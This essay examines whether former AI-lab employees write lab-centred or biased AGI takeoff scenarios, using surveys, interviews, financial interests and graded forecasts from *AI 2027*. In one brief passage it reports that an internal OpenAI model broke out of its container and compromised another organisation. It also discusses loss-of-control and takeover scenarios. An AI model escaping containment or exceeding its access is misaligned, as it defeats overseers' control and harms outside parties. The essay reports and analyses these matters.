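Some people who did work at OpenAI had very different expectations. Paul Christiano was doing safety research there in 2019 when he published "What failure looks like". It describes a future in which no single lab matters much and people gradually lose control as AI systems throughout the economy pursue measurable targets that drift away from what anyone wanted.

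Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI and left it for the second time in February 2024, about two months before Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner left. In October 2025, while running an education start-up, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He expected AI to continue the past century's pattern of economic growth, with no sudden jump, whereas Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner described an intelligence explosion.

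The table sorts these works by whether the author had worked at a lab and by who determines the outcome. It lists *AI 2027* as lab-centred only because critics describe it thatway, although the President matters about as much to the plot as OpenBrain's leaders do.

| | One lab's project mostly determines the outcome | Many companies, or governments, determine it |
|---|---|---|
| Author had worked at a lab | *AI 2027* (lead author only) | "What failure looks like"; *Situational Awareness*; Karpathy's forecast; *Plan A* (Kokotajlo only) |
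| Author had not worked at a lab | Yudkowsky in the 2008 debate; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; Clymer's story | Hanson in the 2008 debate; *What 2026 looks like* |

Every cell of the table contains at least one example, so having worked at a lab is neither necessary nor sufficient for writing about a single dominant one. The table can't show whether insiders are more likely to write that way, because it covers a few well-known examples, not a representative sample. Several of the authors also know each other and read the same websites. A fair test would need many more scenarios, classified by someone who doesn't know who wrote them.

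*What 2026 looks like* allows a more direct comparison because Kokotajlo wrote it before he joined OpenAI. Much of it is about propaganda and an internet that splits into hostile camps. Several big companies have similar models at the same time, and there is no equivalent of OpenBrain. This is the best evidence for Gyges's narrower claim, since a single dominant company appears in Kokotajlo's stories only after he had worked at OpenAI.

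But the two stories cover different periods of AI development. The 2021 story stops before AI takes over AI research, and OpenBrain's advantage in *AI 2027* comes largely from that takeover. Kokotajlo was also writing about a single winner three years before he joined OpenAI. In his 2019 post "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", he argued that even if AI improved gradually, a project with a modest lead might become able to overpower everyone else.

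The detail about life inside the company seems new in 2025, and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI probably did influence it. Admirers have this detail in mind when they say that he knows how a lab works, so the same experience may have given him both that knowledge and a habit of focusing on one company.

### Who joins, who leaves and who writes

Even if former lab employees wrote more lab-centred scenarios than other people, their jobs might not be the reason. People who expect AI to change the world soon have more reason to apply to an AI lab, and a lab has more reason to hire them. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published a detailed forecast of AI progress.

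Aschenbrenner had also written about AI before OpenAI hired him. A former employee told Goldman about a talk Aschenbrenner gave at a company-wide meeting, which previewed themes he later published in *Situational Awareness*. He could have picked up those themes at OpenAI, but he was also spreading them there.

People who leave and then write about it are also an unusual group. Someone who leaves on good terms for a better job has little reason to publish a long warning. Gyges expects a person who quits publicly to have a complaint against the company and then to tell a story about it. Two departures in the autumn of 2026 show how far this is true.

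David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He then resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he told the radio host Scott Simon that the culture at OpenAI "is broken".

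Robinson complains that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson's story is about one company, as Gyges would predict, but he compares the danger to an industrial accident and wants labs to be as careful as nuclear plants. A person can therefore spend years at OpenAI and have a serious grievance against it without writing about an intelligence explosion.

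Jacob Coxon fits less well. He believes in something like a fast takeoff, but he blames a race between several labs. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he resigned and left the industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thinks researchers can see the danger but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He added that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

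The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct about the danger. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Coxon's alarm can't be explained by bitterness about his employer, because a colleague who stayed shares it. The two men differ over whether to keep working at a lab. The public hears more from those who leave because their resignations are news. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

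Legal agreements also limit which former employees become authors. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused. They were also not supposed to mention that the promise existed. After the news site Vox exposed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and would release former staff from the promise. Before that, anyone who had signed risked a great deal of money by publishing a critical account. Readers therefore heard mostly from people who had refused to sign, who are probably more worried about AI, or angrier with OpenAI, than the average person who leaves.

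Former lab employees who write takeoff scenarios cared enough to join, objected enough to leave and felt free to talk, so it is hard to treat them as typical of lab staff. This selection also weakens the argument that the job shaped their views, because it would produce a group of alarmed former insiders even if working at a lab changed nobody's mind.

### What the authors stood to gain or lose

Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to the *New York Times*, and made up most of his net worth. Owning OpenAI shares would give a writer a financial reason to make the company look valuable, which is the kind of bias Gyges worries about. But Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected to lose his shares. It would be odd for him to risk most of his wealth for the right to criticise OpenAI and then distort a forecast to protect the same shares.

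His refusal may have given him a reason to go on believing that the danger from AI is great, because he made a large sacrifice over it. Gyges mentions that Kokotajlo also has an interest as the head of a think tank, since *AI 2027* makes outside experts and oversight look essential. Both interests would tempt a writer to exaggerate how fast and dangerous AI will be, but not to favour OpenAI.

Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes his warning more credible than the same warning from a shareholder, though he could still have other motives or be sincerely wrong.

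In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. The other two had worked at Google DeepMind. One of them was Nanda, so he was defending an ally when he replied to Gyges a year later. The letter said that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and risks of their systems but have little obligation to share it. It asked them to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

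The letter's signatories told the public that people inside labs know important things that others don't, so they have a reputation to protect on the point in dispute here. Having taken that position might lead them to overrate inside knowledge and to see a whistleblower as a natural turning point in a plot, as in *AI 2027*. But the labs did not want employees to have the right to disclose such things, so the letter gives little reason to think that they had absorbed their employers' outlook.

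Kokotajlo had also noticed the kind of pressure that Gyges describes. In August 2024 he told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what they could publish. Because he had noticed the slant, he could try to correct for it, and it had contributed to his decision to leave. Gyges could still take his account as confirmation that the company controlled the information around its employees.

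Aschenbrenner's financial interest is much larger. His fund, also called Situational Awareness, bets on companies likely to benefit from AI. A spokesperson told Goldman in 2025 that Aschenbrenner had put almost all his net worth into it. He told Patel in the interview that accompanied the launch, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." Some former colleagues suspected he had been preparing the fund while still at OpenAI. Some safety researchers thought he had "sold out" by turning their warnings into a sales pitch.

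The fund managed more than $1.5 billion in October 2025. Reports of its size before the crash in July 2026 range from more than $20 billion to a peak of $45 billion. Roytburg writes that Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, so he had to sell when AI-related shares fell and banks demanded more collateral. The fund lost 67% in a month but was still up 80% for the year. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (November 2026) gives the latest figure, more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments. An estimated $5 billion of that is a stake in Anthropic.

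Up to half of Aschenbrenner's fund therefore depends on Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. In the summer of 2026 he also married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. If he wrote a new scenario today, readers would have more reason to check it for favouritism towards Anthropic than towards his former employer.

The fund's public investments suggest a different focus. Fortune (2026) examined its filings in March and concluded that Aschenbrenner was betting mainly on electricity and computing capacity, not on the companies that build AI models. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that by the end of September the fund again held shares in companies that supply electricity or computing capacity, including more than $440 million in the Australian cloud company SharonAI.

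Suppliers of power and computing earn more when these are scarce and customers urgently need them. An investor in these suppliers gains if readers expect rapid AI progress and enormous demand for data centres, and loses if governments or courts stop companies from building them. This former insider has built his business around shortages of power and chips, so he has no reason to play them down, although critics complain that former insiders ignore such physical limits.

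Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic and a friend of Aschenbrenner, sees the fund as proof of sincerity. He imagines Aschenbrenner saying that he is "literally putting my money where my mouth is". Investing shows that Aschenbrenner believed his own argument, at least when he bought. But an investor can profit from a mistaken idea if other people come to believe it before he sells, and he can lose money on a correct one if he has borrowed too much. Neither the 47% gain in the first half of 2025 nor the losses of July 2026 shows whether AGI will arrive when he said it would.

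### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Even if OpenAI gave Kokotajlo the idea that one lab would pull ahead, the idea could still be correct. OpenAI's staff might believe it because it helps them raise money, because they have watched their own models improve, or both.

The origin matters more when readers have to take an author's word for something. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and then a former insider makes it. If the insider would make the claim 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the reader should raise the estimate to about 63%. If the insider is biased and would make it 90% of the time when it was true and 75% of the time when it was false, the reader should raise the estimate only to about 34%. Learning about the bias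 removes nearly all the reason to trust the author, but it gives the reader no reason to go below 30%. Critics therefore go too far when they conclude that a scenario must be wrong because a former OpenAI employee led it.

Readers can check many claims in *AI 2027* without trusting its writers, for example by comparing its figures for computing power or test scores with public data. Gyges thinks that large language models are the wrong kind of technology and that any reasonable forecast for AGI runs to ten years or more. His low opinion of OpenAI's fundraising doesn't make him wrong about that, and people can judge it by what the models do.

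The scenario's effect on its readers also doesn't show where it came from. Gyges thinks *AI 2027* helped OpenAI by making the race with China look unavoidable. He cites an interview in which JD Vance, who had read the scenario, said he didn't know whether the United States could pause, because China might not. Another reader was encouraged that a vice president hadn't dismissed a pause outright. A third pointed out that the same predictions would have had much the same effect if someone with no connection to OpenAI had written them.

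Kokotajlo's career matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how a lab's leaders would react if their safety team asked them to shut down their best model. He had seen OpenAI's leaders deal with safety staff, which makes his judgement worth more than a stranger's. He had also just quit over safety, which may have made him expect the worst of them. Readers can't separate these influences from his biography alone, but they can compare his account with those of other people who have worked in the labs, especially those who stayed or left without a quarrel.

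## What researchers inside the companies know and believe

People who work at a lab learn how research gets done there, what the unreleased models can do, what the leaders plan and how colleagues respond to warnings. Some of this knowledge stays useful for years and some is out of date within months, so its value depends on which parts a former employee uses when writing a scenario.

### What people learn at a lab and how long it stays useful

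Much of the craft of AI research never reaches published papers. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities about their daily work. Their work followed a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and results. Ideas mattered a great deal but took little time, while coding and debugging took a lot. Large projects also need people to divide compute among jobs, watch training runs for hardware faults and fix whatever breaks. Owen notes that researchers have written less about this work, although it is vital at labs with huge compute budgets.

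In interviews published by Forethought as *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former lab researchers how experiments get chosen. One described a backlog of experiments waiting for computing time. Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, where the main constraint is the time needed to write the code. But small tests can mislead, since training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2 and still work on GPT-3 or GPT-4, so someone has to judge which failures to ignore. The five disagreed about how well labs use their chips. One view was that labs already allocate them very efficiently. Another researcher thought that company teams sometimes work on things of doubtful value and that executives can slow the flow of information.

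Former employees' sense of which experiments are worth running probably stays useful for years, but their knowledge of daily work at a lab goes out of date sooner. The people Owen interviewed in 2024 wrote most of their code themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner left in April 2024 and never worked in a lab that used AI this heavily. Because the companies publish these figures themselves, an attentive outsider now knows more about research automation than either man could have learned on the job.

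Knowledge of unreleased models becomes outdated fastest. Field (2026) recalls in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before the public knew of it. OpenAI's staff lost that head start on the day of the release. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo had been gone from OpenAI for a year. The head start will grow if labs keep more of their models to themselves. Field writes that in July 2026, a model that only OpenAI could use broke out of its container and compromised another organisation. People who judge the state of AI by released products had no way to test that model.

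Leaders' plans change with the competition and the money available. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters in July 2026 that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Someone who left in 2024 could at most have predicted these statements. Rank also affects what employees know, since Kokotajlo had no inside view of the board's fight with Altman even while he worked at OpenAI.

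The way a company treats warnings may change more slowly. David Robinson, who left OpenAI more than two years after Kokotajlo, also complained about how it handles safety. But this is one person's account, and a company's habits may also change as the people who set them leave.

Confidentiality agreements limit how former insiders can use knowledge that is still current. Kokotajlo, for example, remained bound by such agreements after he resigned. They usually cover unpublished results, training methods and internal plans. In practice, an author can't help remembering these things when he picks a number for a scenario, but he can't cite them. If a critic objects to the number, he can't produce the document that would settle the matter. He can still write freely about how long projects tend to take or how managers react to bad news.

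### What 25 researchers said in 2025

Interviewers can learn some of what companies keep secret by promising anonymity. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in August and September 2025. The interviewers withheld participants' names and let them review their quotations. The study is unusual in distinguishing people at labs from people who had left.

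Of the 182 researchers invited to the study, 25 took part. Seven were found through papers on self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts made in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains AI safety researchers and paid for the study. People who already worry about research automation were probably more likely to hear of the study and agree to take part. That weakens the main result, in which 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

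In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt that AI progress would become explosive, so at least 11 of the 20 who named the risk also voiced a doubt. Eleven participants mentioned limited compute, and five mentioned limited data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because an AI can generate any number of ideas.

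The groups differed most over whether researchers can already see a fairly clear path to AI that does AI research.

| Group | People | View of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Working at a lab | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Formerly at a lab | 4 | Mixed |
| Universities | 9 | Divided, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Other companies and nonprofits | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

The four former lab researchers, the people most like Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, had no common view. If a few years at a lab permanently fixed people's beliefs, these four should have sounded like the seven who were still there. Perhaps doubters are more likely to leave, or perhaps belief weakens once colleagues stop talking about the subject every day. Four people are too few to show which explanation is right, and another four might have agreed with each other. Still, this study doesn't support treating a confident former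 insider as representative of former insiders.

The way the answers were sorted is another reason for caution. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and no second reader repeated the work to check them. Field and colleagues had Claude classify each person's position for the charts that compare the groups. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose staff they had interviewed. The groups are so small that moving one or two people to another category could change how the groups compare.

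Field and colleagues also asked whether labs would release models that can speed up AI research. They write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. In the body, they count only the 20 people who gave a clear answer. Ten expected labs to keep the models in-house, four expected public release, and six gave more complicated answers. They don't explain the difference, but the abstract describes a broader outcome that includes governments and a gradual trend, and some of the six may fit it. One participant, for example, expected labs to keep their best model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it. But even the ten and all six add up to only 16. On either count, few participants expected labs to release their best research models to everyone.

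People who expected secrecy mostly said that rivals could use a released model to catch up and that compute is scarce. A former lab researcher said that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' pay, so a lab would gain more by using the model internally than by renting it out. But a start-up founder thought that researchers expect too much secrecy because they think about superintelligence, while their companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue.

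Participants constantly brought up competitors, and government intervention came up in seven interviews, despite the complaint that insiders forget about both. One researcher then working at a lab predicted that if a company kept such a model to itself, "the FBI would raid them". Three participants doubted that a lab could keep a lead by secrecy, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other teams make the same discoveries. *AI 2027* includes the spies, but OpenBrain still keeps its lead over its American rivals.

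Seventeen participants agreed with *AI 2027* that AI would progress from coding help towards independent research. Such agreement is not fully independent evidence, because the scenario had been out for four months and the interviewers' list of questions included whether people had read it and how it compared with what they expected.

### Why lab staff and academics disagree

A former lab researcher thought that first-hand experience explained most of the difference in views between people at the labs and at universities. Lab employees remember what the models could do two and four years earlier. They also remember the objections they heard each time that turned out to be wrong. Some of this evidence is public, since anyone can compare GPT-2 with GPT-4, but reading about progress probably persuades people less than being repeatedly surprised by it at work.

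Lab staff also said their leaders encourage them to talk about self-improving AI. One was impressed that leaders raise worries about it themselves. Another said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI have these discussions, whereas academics fear losing funding if they do. Participants added that people who already believe in the technology tend to move from universities to labs. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

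Academics face pressures too. A professor said that scepticism is part of the culture, and that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". An academic's doubts may therefore come from the workplace as much as a lab researcher's confidence does, so siding with people who have no shares in the companies is not enough to avoid bias.

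The four former lab researchers are a mixed group whose cases fit all of these explanations, but a larger group could help to tell them apart. If first-hand experience produces the belief, people should keep most of it after they leave. If encouragement from leaders produces it, the belief should fade once they have left. If labs mainly attract believers, people should have held it before they arrived, as Kokotajlo did.

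A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money, and that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible. This suggests that working close to advanced AI isn't enough to convince people of the possibility. However, Chinese companies trail the American leaders, and the evidence is one professor's impression.

Employers can also make their staff more cautious about AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work, and its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR had earlier found that programmers overestimate how much time AI saves them. Its researchers tentatively think that staff who know this result correct for it, which would make their answers more accurate. But they allow that the staff may correct too much, or may do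 work that AI helps with less.

Leaders' encouragement became very public in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warn that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They ask the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

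The statement's signatories are by far the largest sample of lab staff on the subject, but a poor guide to what staff think privately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, so their employees could sign without defying their leaders. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories in a copy of the list made on 28 July: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta, and the rest from elsewhere. Of these, 267 withheld their names, although their executives had signed openly. Some may just have wanted privacy, but this suggests that many lab employees don't feel free to speak even when their leaders agree with them. According to The Decoder, the signatories who left comments did not all agree.

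The statement counts against the claim that people in labs consider only their own company. Its signatories argued that no company or country could safely slow down alone, and they asked governments to act. A critic could answer that they made this appeal only in 2026, when the companies had decided that it suited them.

### Other interviews and surveys

Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five lab researchers in March 2024, a month before Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner left OpenAI. The interviewers described a lab in which each employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much mental work. They asked how much faster AI would then improve if compute kept growing at its usual rate. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times faster, and most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main obstacle.

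OpenBrain's fourfold and tenfold speedups in *AI 2027* both lie inside that range, although the five researchers were estimating progress in AI as a whole, not just in algorithms. They also clearly took at least one physical limit seriously. Forethought thanks Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland for their comments, and both went on to write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Neither had worked at a lab, but both had read what lab researchers thought about the scenario's central question, so they could have learned that part of the inside view without Kokotajlo.

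The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks, and they say the group best represents people who expect fast progress. Even so, the highest estimate was ten times the lowest. Owen's eight interviewees also disagreed. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, two expected only a modest effect on research, and four were in between. One of them considered a productivity gain of 20–50% extremely optimistic. Owen does not compare people by employer, so his interviews can't show whether lab staff were the optimists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk from the same data.

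Most large surveys mix lab staff with other respondents, which makes it hard to tell how their views differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts and found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. But only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. If those 20 expected much faster progress than the other 56, the group's median might not show it.

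Lab staff were also less likely to respond. Employees of the top labs, which Murphy and colleagues define more broadly than those five companies, made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. When the researchers gave this group about twice its original weight, along with other adjustments, the overall results barely changed. That is mildly reassuring, but medians often change little when a small group gets more weight, and the employees who didn't respond may think differently from those who did.

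The clearest gap is between the panel's experts and the heads of the labs, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. On average, panel members gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like the fastest of three scenarios, the one closest to the lab leaders' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026 the median expert still did not expect AGI until 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute gives one figure for all the experts, so it is unclear whether ordinary lab researchers are closer to their leaders or to the economists.

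In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025). In Field's interviews, 12 of the 21 people who addressed a similar question expected scaling to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. A person could consistently give both answers, because a system could do AI research well without being an AGI, so the survey doesn't necessarily show that academics disagree with the companies. The best-known sceptic in Fortune's article, Yann LeCun, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He had seen a leading lab from the inside for years and thought that scaling up language models would not be enough.

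Asking current lab staff, former lab staff and outsiders the same questions would give a better comparison, which is why METR wants to repeat its survey inside the major AI companies. Anthropic has polled its staff about AI's effect on their work, but the polls included no outsiders for comparison, and METR notes that some had fewer than 20 respondents. Field wants the American government to interview lab researchers regularly and anonymously, so that officials can hear what researchers expect separately from what their companies announce. Interviewing the same people again after they leave the labs could also show how quickly a former insider's knowledge goes out of date.

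## How well insiders and outsiders have forecast AI progress

If working at an AI lab helps people forecast AI progress, the forecasts of people who have worked at one should come true more often than those of outsiders. Enough time has passed to check many of the claims in *What 2026 looks like*, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* before he had worked at a lab, so it shows how well he could forecast without inside knowledge.

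### Kokotajlo's record before OpenAI

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo expected language models to write "notes to self", now called chain of thought, as they worked towards an answer. He also wrote that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run for longer before answering. He imagined "bureaucracies" in which several models divide up a job and check each other's work, much as today's coding agents do.

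Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" with him and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". She credits him with predicting training runs that cost more than $100 million, and enough revenue in 2023 to pay for them. He also predicted the US effort to keep advanced chips from China, but he expected it in 2024 and it began in 2022.

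He was wrong about how agents would develop. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal, but they mostly used problems in maths, coding and web research. He also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users. He told Collier that he hadn't considered how expensive it is for a model to process video, or how little extra revenue a company would get for it. He might have avoided that mistake if he had first spent a year working at an AI company.

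Kokotajlo's biggest error was expecting AI propaganda and censorship to spread so far that liberals and conservatives would be using entirely separate technology by 2026. He thinks he was probably wrong about AI propaganda and censorship in general, though he adds that the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

Kokotajlo also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but new factories opened late and the shortage got worse. Critics complain that former insiders ignore physical limits, but he underestimated the chip shortage before he worked at an AI lab.

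In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were fully correct, but only seven of the 16 about 2024 were, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. The grader calls the scoring subjective and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, by then Kokotajlo's co-author, so the result isn't fully independent.

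None of this success can come from experience at a lab. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was "just reasoning through the implications of the technology that was already available", and that he got lucky with the exact years. Luck also matters because the essay's accuracy is the reason people reread it. If the essay does show skill, he had that skill when he arrived at OpenAI. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that OpenAI hired him partly because of the essay. Any accurate forecasts he made after leaving could therefore reflect the ability that helped him get the job rather than what he learned there.

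### *AI 2027* against events

Kokotajlo's team graded its own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They scored each measurable prediction by pace, with 1 meaning that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 meaning that they moved half as fast. Overall, they estimated that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so they averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%.

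The team thought that by the end of 2025 AI was speeding up research less than the scenario predicted, and only about as much as they had originally assumed for the start of the story. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas the scenario has companies worth that much in June.

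Most of the descriptive claims in *AI 2027* held up, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but bungle real work. The most important exception for the dispute about insiders is OpenBrain's lead. The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the team now thinks the top American companies were within two months of each other. Critics who say the scenario makes too much of a single company were therefore right about 2025.

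Outsiders made similar mistakes about the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey from early 2025. Respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%, and they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent check after six months, found that no agent beat the computer-use score the scenario predicted for August until October. Forecasts of benchmark scores were commonly somewhat too optimistic that year, so this error is weak evidence about OpenAI's influence.

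Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%, partly because it no longer counted the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one that had missed badly, or the compute predictions for late 2025.

Some of the scenario's claims about 2026 are now testable:

- **Coding agents.** The scenario called its section on early 2026 "Coding Automation". By February, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, note. This prediction was right.
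- **Revenue.** The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The scenario was too cautious.
- **Time horizons.** A model's 80% time horizon is the length of coding task, in skilled human time, that it completes four times out of five. A typical run of the team's original timelines model that matched the scenario had this reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The real figure passed three hours in April, and Todd thinks six hours by December is on track. That is too low by a factor of 20.
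- **China and security.** By August, the team had seen no sign that Beijing was merging the country's AI projects, as it does in the story in mid-2026. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by then. Their estimate that China would be about six months behind looked roughly right.

The miss on time horizons can be consistent with the team's grading of its 2025 predictions, which found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace the same model predicted. The model's curve gets much steeper later on, so its forecast can look accurate for a year and then be far off.

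### The criticism of the timelines model

That steepening curve had already drawn the most detailed criticism of *AI 2027*. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time, but the timelines model allowed for "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. That date depends heavily on the 10% figure, which can't be estimated precisely from a few years of data.

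titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) attacked this curve and much else in the model. titotal, a computational physicist who says he is no expert on AI, could go through the whole model in his spare time because it was only about 300 lines of code. He objected that the team had not justified the superexponential curve and that very different stories fit the same data. He also questioned a graph the team had shared. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged an error in a graph it shared, which showed time horizons growing faster than in a typical run of its own model. Measured against the erroneous curve, real progress was at 0.66 of the expected pace, when the correct figure was 1.04.

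*The practical value of flawed models* also expresses doubt about the curve. The blogger had tried the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, by contrast, argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data. A close fit matters less if there are good reasons to expect the trend to change, for example because AI starts to speed up AI research. But the forecast then depends on those reasons, and the curve only makes it look precise.

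Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out. He had already released a revised model that month, which titotal thought fixed some of the problems but not most of them. The team later replaced the model altogether, and in August 2026 it also stopped relying mainly on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes a large part of titotal's case by listing "huge weaknesses" in the old approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a lab's programmers, and people who disagree about how superexponential the trend is get very different dates from the same data.

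Lab experience played little part in this dispute. Lifland has never worked at a lab, and titotal needed only the published code to find the mistakes. The team's openness helped more in exposing them than inside knowledge could have.

### How the authors' dates moved

In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* to clarify that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, not their median. A forecaster can consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still think AGI will probably come later.

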